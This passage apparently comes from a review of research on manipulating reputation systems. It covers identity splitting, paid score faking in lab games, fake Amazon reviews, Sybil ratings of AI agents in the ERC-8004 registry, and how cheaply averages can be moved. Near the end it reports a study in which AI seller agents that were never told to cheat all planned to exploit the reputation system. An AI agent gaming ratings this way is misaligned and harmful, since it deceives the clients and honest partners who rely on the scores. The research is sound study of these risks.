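| Beta score | 49% | Profitable |
| Square of the number of successes | 20% | Harmful |

Splitting is neutral when the measures of the two parts add up to the measure of the whole. The beta score is far from additive because it estimates a rate. Each half of the record scores 0.83, almost as much as the 0.86 for the whole. Even an identity with no record scores 0.5, so adding one would raise the member's share to 44%. A score that works well for choosing partners can therefore be a poor basis for paying them.

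Squaring the number of successes discourages splitting but rewards merging. Two members who pooled their records under one name would receive 80% instead of 67%. A minimum record for admission has similar effects. If the coalition required 15 successes, neither half of a split record would qualify, but two weak members could qualify by pooling their records.

Paying agents by their number of successes prevents both abandoning and splitting identities, but it rewards volume rather than reliability. An agent with 100 successes in 200 jobs would earn more than one with 90 in 90. Subtracting failures seems to solve this only if agents keep all their identities. In that case, splitting gains an agent nothing, because the scores of its separate identities add up to the score it would have had under one.

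Suppose an agent succeeds in all ten of its safe jobs and in three of ten risky ones. Under one identity, it has 13 successes and seven failures, for a net record of 6. If it does the risky jobs under a second identity, it can abandon that identity's record of −4 and keep 10. To prevent this, the second identity would have to cost more than the extra four points are worth.

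## Manipulation measured in experiments and in deployed systems

Suppose contractor C, whose true trust value is 0.7, fakes a value of 0.72. In the earlier example, the client would still choose B, so nobody loses anything. If C fakes 0.8 instead, the client chooses C because C is cheaper, and the client's expected gain is 5.5 instead of 6 with B. The number of false scores can therefore differ from the number of bad choices, and neither measures the size of the loss.

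Most data from deployed systems cover only false scores. Laboratory experiments can come closer to measuring the resulting losses because the researchers know how each participant actually behaved. The experiments also let participants decide whether to cheat, whereas Kerr and Cohen programmed the attackers in their simulations.

### Choosing partners by true records

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, had 243 people play a cooperation game in groups of 17 to 25. In each of 25 rounds, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours in a network or defected against all of them. For every neighbour who cooperated, a cooperator earned 7 points and a defector earned 10, so defecting earned more in any single round. Players could then drop neighbours and propose links to other people.

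Players were free to drop partners, but when they knew nothing about one another's past, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 20%. When they could see at least everyone's last action, cooperation stayed between 50% and 60%, because they could tell whom to drop.

Players accepted more proposals from people with better records, and they gave extra weight to the latest action. When they could see five actions, their choices fitted the formula

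reputation = 1/6 × last action + 5/6 × share of cooperative actions,

where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Someone who had cooperated three times in five but defected last scored 0.5, the same as someone who had cooperated only twice but did so last. A cheat could therefore repair some of the damage with one well-timed good act. Most players kept a good record but not a perfect one, cooperating in two to four of the last five rounds.

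Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan found in 2015 that cooperation also depends on whose records players can see. It stayed at 50% to 60% when players could see everyone's last five actions, but at about 30% when they could see only their neighbours'. According to the Keynes Fund's summary of this research, *The Effects of Reputational and Social Knowledge on Cooperation*, cooperators formed a separate community when they could see the whole network as well as everyone's record. They earned more from one another than members of the less cooperative community did, although total cooperation was no higher.

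### When people can buy a better score

Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, had 140 students in Lausanne play a similar game in seven groups of 20. Players could fake their scores in only four of the groups. Each group played twice, for 30 rounds each time, without knowing when the game would end.

The payoffs were the same as in the experiment of Cuesta and colleagues. A player's score was the number of times it had cooperated in the last five rounds, from 0 to 5. Neighbours had no names, so a player could not remember who had treated it badly and had to rely on scores. With faking, each round had five steps:

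1. Players saw their neighbours' scores and chose to cooperate or defect.
2. They could raise their own displayed score for that round, at 4 points per unit.
3. They could drop a neighbour and propose a link to a random stranger, knowing only the displayed scores.
4. They accepted or refused the proposals they had received.
5. They collected their payoffs from their current neighbours.

Everyone knew that faking was possible, but nobody could tell which scores were fake.

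A player with a true score of 2 could spend 8 points to display a 4. A defector earned 10 points from each cooperating neighbour, so this fake score was profitable if it kept even one of them from leaving. The charge was the same however many people saw the score, which made faking more worthwhile for players with many neighbours. With seven cooperating neighbours, a defector earned 21 points more than a cooperator and could display a perfect score for at most 20.

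Antonioni and colleagues first tried a price of 9 points, at which very few people bought anything. They expected a very low price to make the scores almost useless. The amount of faking they observed is therefore specific to the price they chose and is not an estimate of how many people would cheat elsewhere.

Average cooperation barely changed. The true scores at the end did not differ significantly between groups that could fake and groups that could not. But with only seven groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

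About 60% of players bought less than half a unit per round on average, and the other 40% were regular fakers, though Antonioni and colleagues call this dividing line somewhat arbitrary. The fakers cooperated less than the others, but their displayed scores looked much the same. They typically raised a true score of 0 or 1 to about 3, so a filter for suspiciously high scores would have missed most of them. A score of 3 was enough to keep their neighbours and cost less than a perfect score.

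The fakers earned more than the honest players, even after paying for their fakes. They earned about as much as the average player in the groups without faking, so the honest players bore nearly all the losses. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.370 with faking and 0.271 without it.

A reputation system can increase inequality even when it works. In simulations from *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021), truthful scores sometimes increased inequality because persistent defectors lost their partners. But they almost always made people's earnings match their cooperation more closely, a result partly supported by data from nine experiments. In the groups studied by Antonioni and colleagues, faking had the opposite effect, and players who cooperated more earned less.

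Total earnings were also lower with faking. Some of the difference was the points players spent on fakes, which went to nobody. In a real market, a reviewer might receive that money, so the group would not lose it. The rest came from slightly less cooperation and slightly fewer links. Players accepted fewer proposals than in the groups without faking, probably because they doubted the scores, and honest players would have lost partners too as a result. The difference in total earnings was statistically significant only when Antonioni and colleagues counted each group's two games as independent, although the same people had played both.

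### A simulation with 500 players

Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, simulated larger groups to test whether they would behave in the same way, using settings chosen to match the 2016 results. Half the agents were fakers, which defected outright 30% of the time. Whenever a faker's displayed score fell below its neighbours' average, it bought a boost up to that average. The other agents bought such a boost only a quarter of the time. Unless a faker defected outright, an agent's probability of cooperating was 0.95 times its neighbours' average score divided by 5, which gives 57% for an average of 3.

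The simulation produced the same pattern with 500 agents and 100 rounds as it did with 20 agents, but with smaller fluctuations. This suggests that the small size of the laboratory groups did not cause the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern would last, because the agents ignored their payoffs and never changed type. Real people who noticed that fakers earned more might start faking too, which could shrink the honest majority.

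Lozano and colleagues stress that they tailored the model to this one experiment. Links in the model were free, so almost every agent soon became linked to every other. They doubt that real people could keep track of that many partners.

### From pairs to coalitions

In all these games, players earned points separately from each neighbour. If one of a cooperator's four cooperating neighbours turned into a defector, the cooperator's income fell from 28 to 21. A coalition that needs every member can lose much more. If five members each deliver with probability 0.9 and their project needs all five, it succeeds 59% of the time. Replacing one member with a faker that delivers half the time lowers this to 33%.

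Places in the experiment were also not scarce, so a faker who gained a neighbour did not take anyone else's place. In a coalition with a fixed number of members, every successful fake shuts somebody out. The experiment therefore leaves out the loss to the rejected candidate, which is one of the main harms of manipulation in coalition formation.

It is also uncertain whether true scores work as well in groups as in pairs. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, cite studies in which scores stopped supporting cooperation when they belonged to groups instead of individuals, or when people cooperated in groups instead of pairs. If scores are less useful in groups, honest coalition members have less to lose from fake ones.

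Real partners, unlike the players in Lausanne, can often remember one another. In *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior*, Ignat, Dang and Shalin (2019) tested a score based only on two people's dealings with each other. Participants played a trust game in which a sender gives up to 10 units, and the receiver gets triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. Showing players this score for their partner improved cooperation as much as showing them the partner's identity.

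Ignat and colleagues calculated such a score for two earlier experiments, with 108 and 36 participants. In most rounds, this personal score predicted behaviour better than a player's average record with everyone. In round 7 of the smaller experiment, it explained 58% of the variation in what receivers did, compared with 20% for the average record.

Other people's false reports cannot distort this kind of score. But it doesn't help anyone choose a stranger, and Ignat and colleagues did not test it against deliberate manipulation.

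### Online markets

Sellers have a reason to manipulate their records because buyers pay more to sellers with good ones. Ignat and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which buyers paid a well-established seller 8.1% more on average than a new seller for the same item. For a seller who expects to sell 50 items worth $100 each, that premium comes to $405. A fake record could earn the same premium until buyers noticed.

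For years, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other publicly. Sellers could answer a negative rating with one of their own, so dissatisfied buyers had a reason to keep quiet. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) documented this retaliation in field data and tested remedies in laboratory markets, including hiding both ratings until each side had submitted its own and adding ratings that only buyers could give. Such changes made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient, though the evidence on efficiency comes from the laboratory rather than the field data.

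eBay chose one-sided ratings. It introduced anonymous detailed ratings of sellers in 2007 and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers in 2008. This solution suits a market with separate buyers and sellers, but members of a coalition may all need to rate one another. Revealing their ratings simultaneously would suit them better, although it would not prevent retaliation on the next project. In a group of three, a member with one bad rating can also easily guess where it came from.

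Scores can become less informative even when nobody is trying to cheat. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that public ratings in an online labour market rose over time by more than better work could explain. Employers gave high marks because they did not want to harm the workers they rated. As the average rose, an ordinary mark did more harm, so the next employer felt more pressure to be generous. Employers were more critical in private feedback. Their public ratings became a poorer guide to which worker to hire, and reliable workers found it harder to stand out.

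Fake reviews are a more deliberate form of manipulation. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' average ratings rose briefly, and the fake reviews increased sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for newer products. This suggests that many buyers had bought products they would otherwise have avoided, but one-star reviews do not measure how much money those buyers lost.

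### Ratings of AI agents in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents can list their services and clients can rate them. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Its data also include transaction fees and some of the payments that agents received.

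Most registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum and Base, 1% of owner accounts held more than half of all agents. But some platforms register agents for their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 to separate addresses. The number of identities is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are active or how many people control them.

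The registry stores ratings but does not calculate an official reputation score. Clients can use it to average the ratings from reviewers they select. The standard warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and it leaves other services to judge which reviewers are trustworthy. Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist, so they analysed the plain average.

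Anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators can rate the agent, on any scale. The average of these ratings has no clear meaning, because some reviewers give marks out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label, and hundreds of entries on Base record revenue instead of quality.

Because the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating can move an average to any level. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to 0. Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but a manipulator could still raise an agent's average from m to a target t by adding

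n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 86 would need four to reach 90. Among ratings that appeared to use this range, the median agent needed only one, and 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed no more than five.

The table gives the cost of a rating and the effect of removing ratings from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as Sybil identities.

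| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

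A manipulator pays the transaction fee, since the registry charges nothing, and would also have to put some money into any new account. This is still far cheaper than manipulating Anduin's flow scores, where ranking first with every buyer would have cost thousands of dollars.

On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues could not trace payments that went through shared accounts, so some agents will have received more. They also did not measure how much a manipulator could gain by changing an agent's score, which is not the same as the agent's income.

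### How reliable the Sybil flags are

A new blockchain account usually needs money for transaction fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, including one on another blockchain.

This method can wrongly flag independent people. Customers who withdraw money from the same exchange may share a first funder, and so may users whose accounts were set up by the same platform. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as first funders to avoid some of these errors, but exchanges and platforms can also pay from ordinary accounts.

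It can also miss manipulators who fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a perfect 100, and all but one of the 80 then became inactive. The researchers identified the group from the contract's transactions and the accounts' behaviour.

The BNB Smart Chain percentages need particular caution because they rest on just 76 reviewers, 45 of them flagged. Twenty accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings there, about three quarters of the total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. Such uniformity is strong evidence of automation, so the flags on these accounts are unlikely to be wrong. But a single mistake about a group this size would change the results for the whole blockchain.

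Automation and common control do not prove an intention to deceive, because a monitoring service that checked thousands of agents from several accounts would look similar. For agents that also had other ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared each agent's average rating with and without the flagged ratings. The flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Promotion is therefore a plausible motive mainly on Ethereum. There, 81% of agents that offered a working service had flagged ratings, which raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points where a comparison was possible.

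Payment records provide a check that does not depend on who funded whom. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that clients use to pay agents. Some of the others may still have been honest, because a reviewer can test whether an agent responds without buying anything. Some ratings included a claimed proof of payment, but the registry does not verify these claims. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with such a claim, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

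The study is thus strong evidence that many scores in the registry do not reflect independent clients' experience. Xiong and colleagues leave to future research whether anyone hired a worse agent or lost money as a result.

They recommend limiting the combined influence of accounts with a common funder, tying ratings to verified payments, and making ratings more expensive when they have more influence. They have not tested these changes. Requiring payment alone would not be enough, because owners could pay their own agents through Sybil customers, as in Anduin's market.

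Such repairs may be harder to make in a registry like ERC-8004 than they were at eBay, which could change its own rules. This kind of registry is what *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) calls an "open environment", a setting in which AI agents operate through public infrastructure without a central governing authority. ERC-8004's designers can revise the standard, but clients still decide for themselves which ratings to count.

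### AI agents as cheats and as judges of partners

No one appears to have published a test of how well AI agents choose coalitions when someone has manipulated the reputation scores. Several papers from 2026 study parts of the problem.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models how LLM agents choose partners as a hedonic game. A coalition's value depends on its size and its members' abilities. In one example, a coalition of two agents has a value of 0.21, and adding a third lowers it to 0.07. The model uses profiles of each agent's abilities instead of reputation scores, so it does not address false reports.

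In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), agents use reputation to choose partners. Each agent starts from its own experience of a partner and adds weighted reports from others. The paper argues that this makes the system robust to false reports, because false reports can adjust an agent's own evidence but not overwhelm it. The argument is weakest when an agent has never worked with a partner, because it has no evidence of its own to weigh against the reports.

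*MiniRep* (2026) deals with attacks more directly, basing its defences on a catalogue of attacks drawn partly from the survey by Hoffman and colleagues. It uses reputation scores to weight the answers of AI agents that debate a question, but not to decide which agents join the debate.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which researchers probed AI sellers for plans to exploit the reputation system, though none had been told to cheat. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game. The researchers detected plans to exploit differences in the value of sales at a rate of 23%, and plans to exploit the delay before ratings catch up at a rate of 16%. These figures measure intentions, not how often the sellers would have succeeded or what buyers would have lost.

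AI agents may also respond to true records differently from people. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation among AI models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Reputation worked significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner, and more detailed information about a partner's past made cooperation slightly less likely. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. If AI agents chose coalition partners this way, even an agent that had never cheated would benefit from whitewashing, because a new identity would help it more than a good record.
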